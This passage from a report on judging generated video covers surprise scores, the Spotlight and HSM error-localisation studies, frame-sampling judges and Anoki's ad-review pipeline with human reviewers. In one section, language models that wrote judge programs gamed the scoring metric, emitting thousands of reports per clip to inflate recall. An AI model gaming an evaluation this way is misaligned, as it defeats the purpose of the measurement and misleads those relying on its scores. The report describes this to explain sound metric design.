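WMReward can improve an average despite such cases, as long as its choices help on more prompts than they hurt. It could gain five points on PhysicsIQ and still choose consistently badly on certain kinds of scene. A team that mostly makes videos of objects landing on tables would care more about those scenes than about the average.

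### Using surprise in a review queue

A team that makes several clips from each prompt should rank them within the prompt. If it has eight clips for each of 100 prompts and time to watch 100 clips, it can watch the highest-scoring clip from each prompt. The 100 highest scores overall could come mostly from clips of splashing water and crowds, which are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026) used a similar approach with another anomaly score. It generated 30 robot videos for each of five tasks and compared the ten highest-scoring videos with the ten lowest within each task.

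Ranking clips within a prompt can't show whether the whole group is bad, so someone still has to check the clip with the lowest surprise before the team publishes it. The rule also gives each prompt one view, whether its eight clips are all fine or all defective.

If there is only one clip per prompt, maximum surprise is the better starting point, but the team should test any threshold separately on each common type of scene. Hristov and colleagues recommend checking that impossible events score higher than possible ones within each type of scene, and that the rates of false alarms and missed violations stay acceptable when the same threshold is used on a new type. Their own threshold flagged every landing that obeyed physics, which a single overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

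None of these studies measured recall, the share of defects reviewers care about that a surprise score would find in a collection of generated clips. Their evidence comes from staged violations, benchmark scores and preferences between clips. A team would need its own sample of blind labels to calculate recall, which is likely to be low for defects that don't involve motion. The score doesn't account for sound or the prompt, and unlike a VLM judge asked to locate errors, it can't name what is wrong.

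For now, surprise scores are better suited to choosing which clips people watch first than which clips they skip. A team can test the score with little effort by repeating the falling-ball experiment with its own clips, such as a cup that stops at a tabletop, a cup that sinks through it, and the same two motions with no table. If the score ranks the clips by how the cup moves rather than by whether the motion is possible, the team should not use it to approve that kind of scene.

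## Spotlight: finding the seconds that contain an error

Surprise scores and C3's confidence maps can direct a reviewer to a suspicious moment or part of the picture, but they don't identify the defect. A VLM given the clip and its prompt can try to identify it by listing errors with a start time, an end time and a short explanation, such as "2.0 to 3.5 seconds: the cup's handle disappears". Chinchure and colleagues built Spotlight to measure how often such lists agree with what people notice. They generated 600 clips from 200 prompts with Veo 3, Seedance 1.0 and LTX-2, and people marked 1,604 errors in them.

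### What people marked

Annotators gave each error a time span, a description, a rating from 1 to 5 for how noticeable it was, and one of six types:

- Prompt adherence: the clip leaves out or changes something the prompt asked for.
- Physics: objects float or follow impossible paths.
- Appearance and disappearance: a person, an object or part of the background suddenly comes or goes.
- Motion: movement is jittery, or objects pass through each other.
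- Anatomy: a body has an impossible shape or bends in an impossible way.
- Logic: two things happen that can't happen together, such as one person holding two poses at once.

The most common errors were failures to follow the prompt, followed by physics errors and things that appeared or disappeared. Veo 3 had the fewest errors, with 507, or about 2.5 per clip, and LTX-2 had the most, with 580.

These counts probably understate the real number of errors. Because there are only 1,604 errors, the 484 clips with three or more can average at most 3.3 each. Chinchure and colleagues acknowledge that no single annotator would write a long list of errors, because it is tedious.

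Spotlight reports a check of 100 marked errors instead of a coefficient of agreement between annotators. The people who checked them rated 93% of the descriptions and 99% of the time spans at least somewhat correct, and 86% of the descriptions and 93% of the time spans at least mostly correct. Most of the marked errors are therefore real, but the check can't measure how many errors the annotators missed.

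### When a report matches an annotation

To score a model, a program compares each error it reports with each error people marked in the same clip. For every pair it calculates two numbers:

- Time overlap, *P*, is the length of the shared time divided by the length of the reported span.
- Similarity of meaning, *S*, is a rating from 0 to 10 by the language model GPT-4o-mini, divided by 10.

A pair counts as a match only if *P* and *S* are both at least 0.7. Each report can match only one annotation, and vice versa. The program chooses the pairing with the highest total score.

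Dividing by the length of the reported span prevents a model from scoring well by marking the whole clip. If an error lasts one second and the model marks all six seconds of the clip, *P* is only 0.17. Models often mark the whole clip, especially the small open model Qwen3-VL. However, a report that covers only half a second of a four-second error gets a perfect *P* of 1, because *P* doesn't penalize missing part of the error.

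GPT-4o-mini's ratings of meaning are a reasonable substitute for human ones, with which they had a correlation of 0.77 on 100 pairs of descriptions. But the standard for a match is strict for triage. GPT-4o-mini's instructions include an example pair with a motorcyclist's head collapsing in the mud in one description and the rider and motorcycle disappearing into the mud in the other. The suggested rating is 6, which is too low to count as a match, although a reviewer sent to that moment with either description would probably see the problem.

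### People and models compared

Chinchure and colleagues also had new annotators mark 80 of the clips, then scored the annotators' lists the same way as the models'. The table gives the share of marked errors that each list matched.

| Who listed the errors | Time and meaning | Meaning alone | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one prompt | 8.0% | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one prompt | 12.6% | 26.7% | 44.3% |
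| Qwen3-VL-8B, a separate prompt for each error type | 13.3% | 30.6% | 49.8% |
| People | 26.8% | 34.4% | 48.5% |

People matched about twice as many errors as the best model when both the time and the description had to be right. When only one had to be right, the best model did about as well as people. A model can therefore describe one error correctly and mark the time of another correctly without fully identifying either.

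Asking about each error type separately seems to improve Qwen a lot, but also makes it report more errors. Qwen listed about 4,700 errors in the 600 clips, nearly three times as many as people had marked. If it matched about 13% of the marked errors, only around one in 20 of its reports matched a marked error.

People also scored low, with a new annotator matching only about a quarter of the errors in the existing lists. This is partly because those lists combine two rounds of annotation. Viewers notice different errors, and some that a new annotator adds may be just as real as those already marked. Models may also report real errors that the lists lack, so an unmatched report isn't necessarily wrong.

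Agreement also depends on the type of error. This table uses the rule that requires both time and meaning.

| Type of error | Matched by people | Matched by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 45.0% | 20.8% |
| Physics | 33.9% | 14.4% |
| Motion | 30.0% | 11.1% |
| Logic | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| Anatomy | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| Appearance and disappearance | 12.1% | 9.0% |

Prompt failures are the easiest to match, probably because viewers know from the prompt what to look for and the error often lasts for much of the clip. People were only slightly better than Gemini at matching things that appeared or disappeared. In one clip, a large part of a car was invisible until someone opened its door. Gemini missed this and reported a problem with the person's body, which looked normal.

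More noticeable errors were easier for both people and models to match, but the gain was larger for people. This is discouraging for triage, because a team most needs a judge to find the errors that customers would notice.

### Precision, recall and F1 on one clip

Suppose the prompt for an eight-second clip asks for a woman pouring coffee while a cat sleeps on the windowsill. People annotate three errors: the cup's handle disappears (1.0 to 3.0 seconds), the woman's hand passes through the table (4.0 to 5.0), and there is no cat (0.0 to 8.0). A model returns four error reports, and the table compares each with the annotation it fits best.

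| Report | Best annotation | *P* | *S* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.5 s: the handle vanishes | Handle | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 4.0–6.0 s: her hand goes through the table | Hand | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3.0–4.0 s: the coffee flows upwards | No cat | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 6.0–7.0 s: her ring changes colour | No cat | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Under the original rule, only the report about the handle matches. The report about the hand describes the error perfectly, but half of its span lies outside the marked time.

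*Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same clips but a looser rule: only the average of *P* and *S* must reach 0.7. Under that rule, the report about the hand also matches, which makes two matches. Precision, the share of reports that match, is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Recall, the share of marked errors that the model found, is 2/3, or 67%. Here both measures count errors within a clip instead of whole clips.

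F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of reports and annotations, which gives 4/7, or 0.57. Under the stricter rule, the same four reports have an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29, so scores from the two studies are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 12.6% of errors in the original study and 29.4% in the later one, which used only 80 of the clips. In the later study, the best workflow described below matched 33% to 50% of errors, depending on how the researchers ran the search, but this doesn't show that it beats the 26.8% for people.

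A correct report that the coffee flows upwards still counts as wrong under F1 if no annotator marked that error. Neither study had people check the reports that matched no annotation, so both studies' precision figures may be too low.

### Why the original score rewards flagging everything

The original study scores a model by how well its matched reports fit and by the share of marked errors it matches (recall). Wrong reports don't lower either score. In the coffee example, the model could add 96 more reports, one of which mentions the missing cat. Recall would rise to 100%, and the original scores would look better, even though 97 of the 100 reports would be useless. F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.06.

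Yadav and colleagues had a language model write and revise programs that use a VLM to find errors, aiming to maximise the average of the two original scores. The winning program made 1,351 reports per clip, or about 200 for every second of video. It matched 84% of the marked errors and got an original score of 0.824, about twice that of the program they later found by optimising F1. Its F1 was 0.003, because only about two in every thousand reports matched a marked error.

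An earlier version of the search, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the programs, reached a median of 52,225 reports per clip by its third round. When the goal was F1, no program's median exceeded five. A team that tunes its own judge should penalize false reports in the score from the start, even if it cares mainly about recall.

### Searching for a better workflow

How well a VLM finds errors depends on the program that calls it. This program selects which frames and questions to give the VLM, which other tools to run and which reports to keep. Yadav and colleagues call this program a harness, and their method for designing one is Harness Search and Merge (HSM).

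The search begins with 50 clips and their marked errors. In each of two rounds, it divides the clips into five groups of ten. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, writes three programs for each group, then rewrites each one three times based on its mistakes. A rewrite replaces the old version only if F1 rises and the number of matched errors does not fall. The search then tests the resulting programs on the other groups and has the language model combine those that find different errors. It ranks the best programs on 24 more clips withheld from the language model. The search does not change the VLM, Qwen3.5-9B. One search tries 144 programs, takes about 14 hours on a graphics processor and costs about $4.60 in fees for the other models.

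The program with the best test result works in three stages:

1. It shows the VLM overlapping or neighbouring stretches of 2.5 seconds at four frames per second, then checks the whole clip against the prompt and for physics errors. Separate tools for tracking motion, comparing images and finding objects suggest up to five more moments, which the VLM checks at eight frames per second.
2. It removes overlapping reports, re-examines the eight with the shortest spans, and cuts every span to at most 0.6 seconds.
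3. It gives points to reports that came from the prompt check, mention physics or lie close to a moment the tools suggested. It discards near-duplicates and vague reports of flicker, then returns the best three.

The researchers tested each method on 80 clips from Veo 3 and Seedance whose prompts the search had not used, and on 200 clips from LTX-2, a generator the search had not used at all. The table shows the average F1 over three runs.

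| Method | Test clips | LTX-2 clips | Reports per test clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one simple prompt | 0.141 | 0.125 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | 0.173 | 0.140 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, one simple prompt | 0.200 | 0.191 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with HSM | 0.234 | 0.213 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with HSM, programs also written by Qwen, 200 training clips | 0.340 | 0.321 | 4.5 |

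HSM scores 0.061 higher on the test clips than the step-by-step prompt, the best of the earlier strategies. Resampling those clips gives a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.106, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Choosing a better VLM can also provide a large part of this improvement, since GLM 5.3 Flash reached 0.200 with a single simple prompt.

The result on LTX-2 is encouraging because teams often change generators. Most of the LTX-2 clips share their prompts with clips available for training, so only the generator is new. On the 40 clips with unseen prompts, HSM's F1 was 0.217, compared with 0.172 for the step-by-step prompt.

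Results depend heavily on which language model writes the programs. With GLM 5.3 Flash writing them, F1 on the test clips was 0.164, and with MiniMax M3.1 Flash it was 0.170, both slightly below the step-by-step prompt. The best results came when Qwen wrote the programs for itself and was allowed to reason at greater length. A team that changes its VLM should also repeat the search. Replacing Qwen with another VLM, Kimi-VL, in the finished programs lowered average F1 from 0.234 to 0.154, and a new search for Kimi-VL raised it to 0.219.

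Some of HSM's improvement may come from fitting the matching rule. A 0.6-second span fits easily inside an error that lasts two or three seconds, so *P* is often 1. The average then reaches 0.7 even when *S* is only 0.4, so the two descriptions may agree only loosely. Returning three reports also suits clips in which people typically marked about three errors. A collection of mostly flawless clips would need a different limit.

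The finished programs take an average of 21 VLM calls, four calls to other tools and 90 seconds per clip, compared with one VLM call and 9 seconds for the simple prompt. The programs need about 25 hours to process 1,000 clips on one graphics processor. This is acceptable if the reports save people time, since marking every error by hand takes about five minutes per clip.

### Clips with nothing wrong

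All 50 training clips contained errors, so the programs had no examples from which to learn when to report nothing. The researchers tested this on IPV-Bench, a collection of generated clips that show impossible events, together with real recordings. The programs found on Spotlight reported at least one error in 99.5% of 400 real clips.

They then repeated the search on IPV-Bench with 50 impossible clips and 12 real ones, and allowed no more than one report per clip. The false alarm rate on the 400 real clips fell to 7.5%. The rate was 15.2% after fine-tuning the VLM on the collection's full training set, and 47.8% with an automatic method for improving the prompt.

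The lower rate came with somewhat lower recall. HSM returned no report for 17% of the impossible clips, compared with 1% for the fine-tuned model. It described the right event in 49% of the impossible clips, compared with 62% for the fine-tuned model. IPV-Bench doesn't mark when the events happen, so these figures measure only whether the descriptions are right.

The figures also show how the two methods would work for choosing clips. Suppose a team has 1,000 clips, of which 100 are impossible and the rest are like the real recordings, and it flags every clip that has a report.

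| Method | Impossible clips flagged | Other clips flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | 83 | 68 | 151 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned model | 99 | 137 | 236 | 42% |

A team with time for about 150 clips would probably prefer HSM, and a team that needs to catch every impossible clip would prefer the fine-tuned model. Both look far better than random selection, but the test is easier than a real review queue because every impossible clip is generated and every other clip is a recording. A method can therefore do well partly by recognising generated video. A fair test would include generated clips in which people found nothing wrong.

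### What a pointer is worth to a reviewer

The best HSM program written by DeepSeek made 240 reports for the 80 Spotlight test clips, and 56 of them matched marked errors. A reviewer who only confirmed or rejected these reports would have to check 184 that matched no marked error, and would not be shown 149 of the 205 marked errors. The program found 19 of 45 physics errors, but only 4 of 28 anatomy errors and 1 of 18 logical errors. Even the best version of HSM, with programs written by Qwen, missed about half the marked errors.

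These results support using the reports to suggest where a reviewer should look first, but not to skip the rest of the clip. Skipping is especially risky for a team that reviews mostly videos of people, because distorted bodies are among the errors the program misses most often.

Precise times also matter less in a short clip with many errors. If three errors of average length fell independently and at random in a 6.5-second clip, they would cover about three quarters of it, so a reviewer who jumped to a random moment would usually land on an error. The report's description is more useful than its times, because it can draw a viewer's attention from someone's face to a vanishing handle.

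### Looking more closely at suspicious frames

Checking every frame closely wastes effort when most of the clip is fine, but checking too few frames misses brief errors. Coarse-to-fine inspection is a quick pass over the whole clip followed by a closer look at the parts that seem suspicious.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to judge whether video generators can carry out visual tasks, such as driving a toy car through a maze or untangling cables. The final frame isn't enough to judge success, because the car may have driven through a wall for a fraction of a second on its way to the exit.

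The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, receives four frames per second in groups of ten. Each group covers a little over two seconds and shares one frame with the next. The judge compares the frames with a checklist of rules, comments on any clear violation, and lists frames that need a closer look. The program then samples the video around those frames at eight frames per second, and the judge checks that part again. A last call, which includes the comments but no frames, merges repeated reports of the same violation and counts how often each rule was broken.

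Under the instructions, the judge should not guess what happened between two frames. If the car is on one side of a wall in one frame and on the other side in the next, the judge should name both frames for closer inspection instead of reporting a collision that neither frame shows. The second pass can then show whether the car drove through the wall or went through a gap.

For an eight-second clip, the first pass uses 32 frames in four groups. If one second looks suspicious, the next pass adds about eight more frames. Sampling the whole clip at the higher rate would take 64 frames.

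He and colleagues compared the judge's scores with more than 1,100 human preferences between pairs of videos. They removed the parts of the method one at a time. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if the scores always separate the preferred video from the other.

| Version of the judge | AUC | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| Without the second, closer pass | 0.772 | 69.5% |
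| Without the small groups of frames | 0.753 | 68.3% |

Both parts helped, and showing the judge a few frames at a time helped slightly more than sampling extra frames. The choice of VLM mattered more than either. With the same method, GPT-5-mini had an AUC of 0.690 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.478, which is no better than guessing. These figures are probably higher than they would be on a random set of videos, because the researchers removed pairs that two annotators disagreed on. The figures also measure scores for whole videos, so they don't show how often the judge named the right frames.

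The first pass limits what the second can find. If an object disappears for a tenth of a second between two normal-looking frames, nothing in the first pass prompts the judge to request more frames there. He et al. found the weakest agreement with people on tasks that depend on how things are connected or contained, such as knots, where small changes are easy to miss in still frames.

Small groups of frames can also lead to more false reports. On the Spotlight clips, Yadav and colleagues tested a simple version that shows Qwen3.5-9B two seconds at a time. It made 9.2 reports per clip, about three times as many as the simple prompt, and had a slightly lower F1 of 0.132. This version already merges reports of the same error from different groups, so merging alone doesn't solve the problem. HSM also ranks its reports and keeps only the best three.

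A review program could use the suspicious frames as bookmarks, opening the clip a second before each one so the reviewer sees the moment in motion, which still frames cannot fully replace.

### When there are hours of footage

Examining every few seconds is practical even for fairly long videos. A 15-minute video has 3,600 frames at four per second, so the first pass of the VGI-Bench method would take about 400 VLM calls. For 100 hours of video, it would take about 160,000 calls, so a program has to choose which parts to send to the judge.

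*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested this situation with real footage, using about 100 hours of YouTube videos in each of seven areas, including drama, history and documentaries. The judges compared two written answers to a question about the footage and chose the one with fewer mistakes, rather than looking for defects in the footage itself. Each question required evidence from two separate parts of the collection. The wrong answers contained false visual details, such as the wrong colour or gesture, that a judge could not detect from the transcript alone.

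A judge received 128 frames. Frames spaced evenly over 100 hours would be about 47 minutes apart. The alternative, retrieval, divides the footage into 30-second pieces and represents the pictures and speech in each as a vector. It then takes two frames from each of the 64 pieces whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. Those pieces cover 32 minutes of the 100 hours.

Retrieval improved accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points, but the best retrieval method found the right parts only 37.9% of the time. The best judge chose the better answer in 75.4% of 630 pairs, while people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a sample of 152. They presumably checked the relevant passages instead of watching 100 hours, since checking each pair cost only about $4.70. Part of the gap between judges and people may exist because the judges had a harder search.

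Other results also suggest that the search is the main problem. Accuracy fell steadily as Islam and Song increased the collection from one hour to 100 hours, while higher resolution and more reasoning barely helped. If a program leaves out the decisive scene, a better judge can't recover it from the remaining frames.

Finding defects in long generated videos could be even harder, because the search has no question to guide it. A program can search for "the man who repairs the boat", but "something wrong" doesn't describe any particular scene. A team could instead search for things that should stay the same, such as the product's label or the main character's coat. The program would collect every scene with the coat, and the judge or reviewer could compare them side by side. This would help find defects that no short clip can reveal, such as a coat that is blue in the first scene and green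 twenty minutes later, but it would miss defects in anything nobody thought to search for.

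## An advertising pipeline: reviewers with and without judge findings

An automated judge's findings are useful only if they help reviewers make better decisions. At Anoki, five reviewers checked 120 generated product ads with such findings on screen, and two people later reviewed half of those ads with the findings hidden. Agarwaal and colleagues report that reviewers marked the product wrong in more than twice as many scenes when they could see the findings. The researchers could not establish how many of the extra marks were correct.

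Anoki evaluated its own pipeline, with its own judges and mostly its own staff as reviewers. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Amagi, which inserts ads into streaming video, promoted an Anoki tool that generates ads in an announcement. But the results are not especially flattering, and Anoki released the reviewers' marks and the judges' findings so that others can check them.

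### Six questions and the judges behind them

Each ad has four or five generated scenes with narration, music and captions. Reviewers answer six questions about it, and each question has its own judge or judges.

| Question | What an answer refers to | How the judge works |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product look right? | Each scene | A VLM watches the clip alongside all the catalogue photos and a product description written by AI |
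| Is the rest of the scene good enough to keep? | Each scene | One VLM watches the clips in order, and another sees four frames per scene |
| Does the narrator pronounce every word correctly? | Each line of narration | A speech-to-text model transcribes the line, and a language model checks any mismatch with the script |
| Is the script accurate and natural? | Each line | A language model compares each claim with the product listing and the text in its photos |
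| Are the voice and music right? | The whole ad | An audio model gives one verdict on the full soundtrack |
| Are the captions well placed and relevant? | Each caption | A VLM watches the finished ad |

Anoki ran the caption judges only after the review round, so reviewers never saw their findings.

Reviewers need the catalogue photos to answer the product question because a defect can look natural. In one ad, a smartwatch had a bright silver buckle, while the real buckle is dark blue. A reviewer who saw only the clip would have no reason to object.

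A better transcription model can be worse at catching mispronunciations. In one ad, the narrator said "bolt neck" instead of "boat neck". A model that outputs the likely intended word will write "boat neck" and hide the mistake. On lines that people had marked as mispronounced, two newer speech-to-text models returned the script word for word 30% and 46% of the time, compared with 6% for the model Anoki uses.

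### From a finding to a verdict

Reviewers watch the whole ad and can replay any scene. If a judge has found a problem, the finding appears under the matching question with the scene and the evidence. A thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's answer, and a thumbs down rejects it. Reviewers can also mark problems that no judge found. They can submit a review only after playing nearly all of the ad, answering every required question and voting on every finding.

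A program then turns the answers into one of three verdicts:

- Reject: the product is wrong in any scene, there are issues in two categories, or two scenes need replacing.
- Edit: there is an issue in one category, or one scene needs replacing.
- Approve: there are no issues.

A person can overrule the verdict, for example by sending an ad with a faulty product for editing. The editor then changes only the scene, line or caption with the problem, and the ad goes through review again. In a separate test on 26 scenes with garbled product text, regenerating the clip at a higher resolution fixed the text completely in 18 and partly in the other eight.

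The product rule is strict. Going by the majority of each ad's reviewers, it would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads.

Anoki's queue puts the ads with the fewest and least serious issues first, while most triage sends people the most suspicious clips. Anoki's order makes sense for a company that needs a few usable ads for each product and doesn't have to fix the rest. But if the order depends on judge findings, an ad whose defects all the judges missed will go near the front, so reviewers can't assume that the first ads are free of defects.

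### What the judges catch on blind labels

The product was wrong in 29 of the 120 blind-labelled scenes from other ads. The product judge scores each scene from 0 to 100 for how faithfully it shows the product. These scores separated defective from clean scenes with an AUC of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5.

Generic scores were close to guessing, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.57. They included two measures of how much the frames resemble the catalogue photos and two video-quality models, DOVER and VideoScore2. VideoScore2 gave its highest mark for visual quality to 107 of the 120 clips. It does not take the catalogue photos as input, so a sharp, well-lit clip of the wrong product can get the highest mark. The best open VLM reached an AUC of 0.73 with Anoki's instructions and photos, but nobody adapted the instructions to it.

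The product judge did best partly because it is given the clip. An earlier judge, with different instructions, was given only the generator's starting picture for each scene. It caught nearly as many defects, 24 of the 29, but flagged 53 of the 91 clean scenes, compared with 30 for the current judge. Eight frames from the clip (AUC 0.80) worked almost as well as the whole clip, so the judge may not need to see motion.

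The table shows how the judges with blind labels performed at their normal settings. The last column divides recall by the flag rate, so random flags would score 1.

| Judge | Defects caught | Flags that were right | Recall divided by flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 26 of 29 scenes | 26 of 56 | 1.9 |
| Pronunciation | 28 of 43 lines | 28 of 90 | 1.5 |
| Caption placement | 15 of 39 captions | 15 of 130 | 1.6 |
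| Caption relevance | 4 of 11 captions | 4 of 51 | 3.8 |

The product judge catches by far the largest share of defects, but it also flags almost half of all scenes. The high ratio for caption relevance is based on only four correct flags.

The product figures are probably too favourable. Agarwaal and colleagues chose the judge's design using the same 120 scenes, and they had left out 26 others, probably the hardest, on which the labellers' votes were split. With only 29 defective scenes, the 90% recall is also uncertain by roughly ten percentage points or more. But the labellers tended to miss subtle defects, so some of the 30 flags counted as false may have been right.

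### Why Anoki puts recall first

A team can raise the product judge's threshold to get fewer false flags, but this also loses defects.

| Setting | Scenes flagged | Defects caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56 | 26 of 29 | 46% |
| Stricter | 21 | 15 of 29 | 71% |
| Strictest | 8 | 7 of 29 | 88% |

The normal setting produces 35 more flags than the stricter one and catches 11 more defects, so reviewers check about three extra flags for each extra defect. Anoki accepts this because missing a defect is worse for it than having a reviewer click to reject a false flag.

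That argument depends on reviewers rejecting the false flags. If a reviewer accepts one, the product rule throws out the whole ad. False flags can then lose good ads as well as waste clicks, so a stricter threshold might be better. The right threshold therefore depends on both the judge's accuracy and how reviewers respond to wrong findings.

### Why reviewers answer every question

High recall from one judge doesn't justify skipping the questions on which other judges found nothing. Skipping them would have removed the script question from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked a script problem.

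Of the script judge's findings, 94% were accepted by most of the ad's reviewers. But the judge passed most of the ads in which reviewers marked a problem, so the acceptance rate alone overstates how well it performed. Before narration, a language model had rewritten the lines the judge flagged in 41 of the 120 ads. This left fewer problems of the kind the judge can detect, so the round may understate how much the judge contributes to the pipeline.

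Some of the 60 reviews may reflect personal taste, since reviewers agreed poorly on the script (kappa 0.26). Anoki's portal still asked every question, which is safer until blind labels on a sample of passed ads show how many real problems the judge misses.

For sound, by contrast, the judge flagged none of the 120 ads, and reviewers marked a problem in only 2 of 278 reviews. Anoki then made the sound question optional, a decision based on reviewers' own answers as well as the judge's results. However, a new narration system could make sound problems common again.

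### The same 60 ads with findings hidden

For the comparison, two people reviewed 60 of the 120 ads (280 scenes in total) without seeing any findings. One, the newcomer, was new to the ads. The other, the returning reviewer, had reviewed them with findings about two weeks earlier.

| Who reviewed the scenes | Product marked wrong with findings | Product marked wrong without findings |
|---|---|---|
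| Majority in the original round | 58% | not tested |
| Newcomer | not tested | 33% |
| Returning reviewer | 57% | 19% |
| Average of the two reviewers | not available | 26% |

The gap between 58% and 26% has a 95% interval from 24 to 39 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between reviewers could explain part of the gap, because the original round involved other reviewers. But those differences can't explain why the returning reviewer's rate dropped from 57% to 19% on the same scenes. Memory of the earlier findings would probably have made that drop smaller.

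The two reviewers were not more lenient about everything. Neither group saw findings about captions, and the newcomer marked the placement of 13% of captions as faulty and the returning reviewer 16%. The majority in the original round marked only 5%, although at least one reviewer had marked 17%. Both groups marked about 5% of script lines or fewer, but the script judge had flagged only 3% of lines, so its findings could not have changed the total much.

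### Attention, time and cost

The returning reviewer marked fewer and fewer product defects when the findings were hidden. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median review time also fell, from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then 1.5.

The last 20 ads were not noticeably better than the others. Two weeks earlier, with findings on screen, the returning reviewer had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of the scenes in these three groups of ads. Seeing findings may therefore help a tired reviewer keep noticing problems, but it may also let them keep marking problems without looking carefully, because a thumbs up fills in the answer.

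This pattern comes from one person, who was seeing the ads for the second time and may have been bored with them. The newcomer also got faster, from 4.3 minutes to 2.5, but kept marking about a third of scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results, so another team should test the effect before relying on it.

Reviews took longer with findings, at a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9 without. At $20 an hour, that is about $1.40 and $1.00 per ad. Over 1,000 ads, showing findings would add about 20 hours. The true review times are longer because the clock started only when a reviewer gave the first answer. It left out the first viewing and most of the work on the first question, which was about the product.

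Reviewers without findings did not mark more scenes when they spent more time. Even when they spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes. A majority of the reviewers with findings had marked it as wrong in 65% of scenes in the same ads.

### Did reviewers see more defects or follow the judge?

Reviewers may have made the extra marks because the judge's findings drew their attention to real defects that people overlook, or because they trusted the judge and accepted its findings. The reason could differ between scenes.

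Suppose reviewers mark 26 of 100 scenes as defective without the judge's findings, and the same 26 plus 32 more with them. These marks alone don't show whether the findings helped. If the defective scenes are exactly those 58, reviewers miss more than half of them without the findings and catch them all with the findings. If only the first 26 are defective, reviewers already catch every defect without the findings, and seeing them leads to 32 false marks.

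The choice matters because one wrong scene rejects an ad. If 26% of scenes are defective and the defects are independent, about a quarter of ads should have no product defect. Under this rule, only three of the 120 ads in the original round would have been approved or edited. The team may be rejecting many good ads, or it may be right to reject nearly everything its generator makes.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers checked the findings. They rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation findings. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled product text, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logo or markings. This doesn't establish that they checked the product findings, though, because a mispronounced word is easier to check than a slightly wrong hinge or wheel.

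Agreement between reviewers is also ambiguous. In scenes that more than one person reviewed, 26 of the 29 problems that the judge had not flagged were each marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. Reviewers may have agreed more on flagged problems because the judge's findings helped them notice subtle defects, or because they all saw the same suggestion.

The newcomer's marks suggest that the judge was not flagging defects that people could readily see. The newcomer marked 36% of the scenes the judge had flagged and, based on the published totals, about 27% of the others. That is a small difference for a judge that did well on the earlier blind labels. The newcomer may have missed many subtle defects or used a different standard. The returning reviewer marked 26% of flagged scenes and only about 4% of the others, but had seen the findings before.

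The judge's error rates don't resolve the matter either. On the 120 blind-labelled scenes, it flagged 90% of defective scenes and 33% of clean ones. In the 60 ads, it flagged 68% of all scenes. If its error rates stayed the same, about 62% of all scenes in the ads were defective, which is close to the share reviewers marked as defective with the judge's findings on screen.

But people who saw no judge findings marked about the same share of scenes in both collections, 24% of the blind-labelled scenes and 26% of the scenes in the 60 ads. If the true share of defects was also similar, the judge must have flagged about 60% of the clean scenes in the 60 ads. The judge's error rate could have changed because the products were different and because Google can update the version of Gemini Flash it runs on without changing the version's name.

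Agarwaal and colleagues say a crossover study with more reviewers would separate the two explanations. In a crossover, each person reviews some ads with findings first and others without findings first, which would remove the effects of order and of differences between people. The study would also need reliable blind labels for the ads. Without them, the team could measure more precisely how much findings change the marks, but not how often findings make the marks correct.

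### What happens when the right answer is known

Researchers have tested the problem more directly outside video, using items with known answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence and compared people's accuracy with and without the model's two most likely answers on screen. Where the model was right, assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. If people had followed wrong suggestions, accuracy on those items should have fallen.

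Anoki could run the same test if it had blind labels for the scenes in its review round. It would compare reviewers' accuracy on defective flagged scenes with their accuracy on clean ones. If the judge's findings raised accuracy on the defective scenes without lowering it on the clean ones, Anoki's low threshold would be much easier to defend.

How the assistance is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested people fact-checking AI-written sentences. The AI assistant was right more often than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then gave raters different versions of the assistant's help on those sentences.

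Raters relied on the assistant too much when they could see its verdict, confidence and explanation, but not when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people with this evidence decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%. It was 89.3% when people decided their share without assistance, and 87.7% when the AI decided every case.

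Anoki's portal shows the judge's conclusion and offers to copy it into the answer, much like the versions that caused overreliance. A less leading version could show the suspicious frame beside the matching catalogue photo and let reviewers decide whether the product is the same, without telling them the judge's verdict. Nobody has tested this on generated video. Any benefit may fade, because Jain and colleagues found that even evidence alone stopped helping once raters were practiced, while the more leading versions became harmful.

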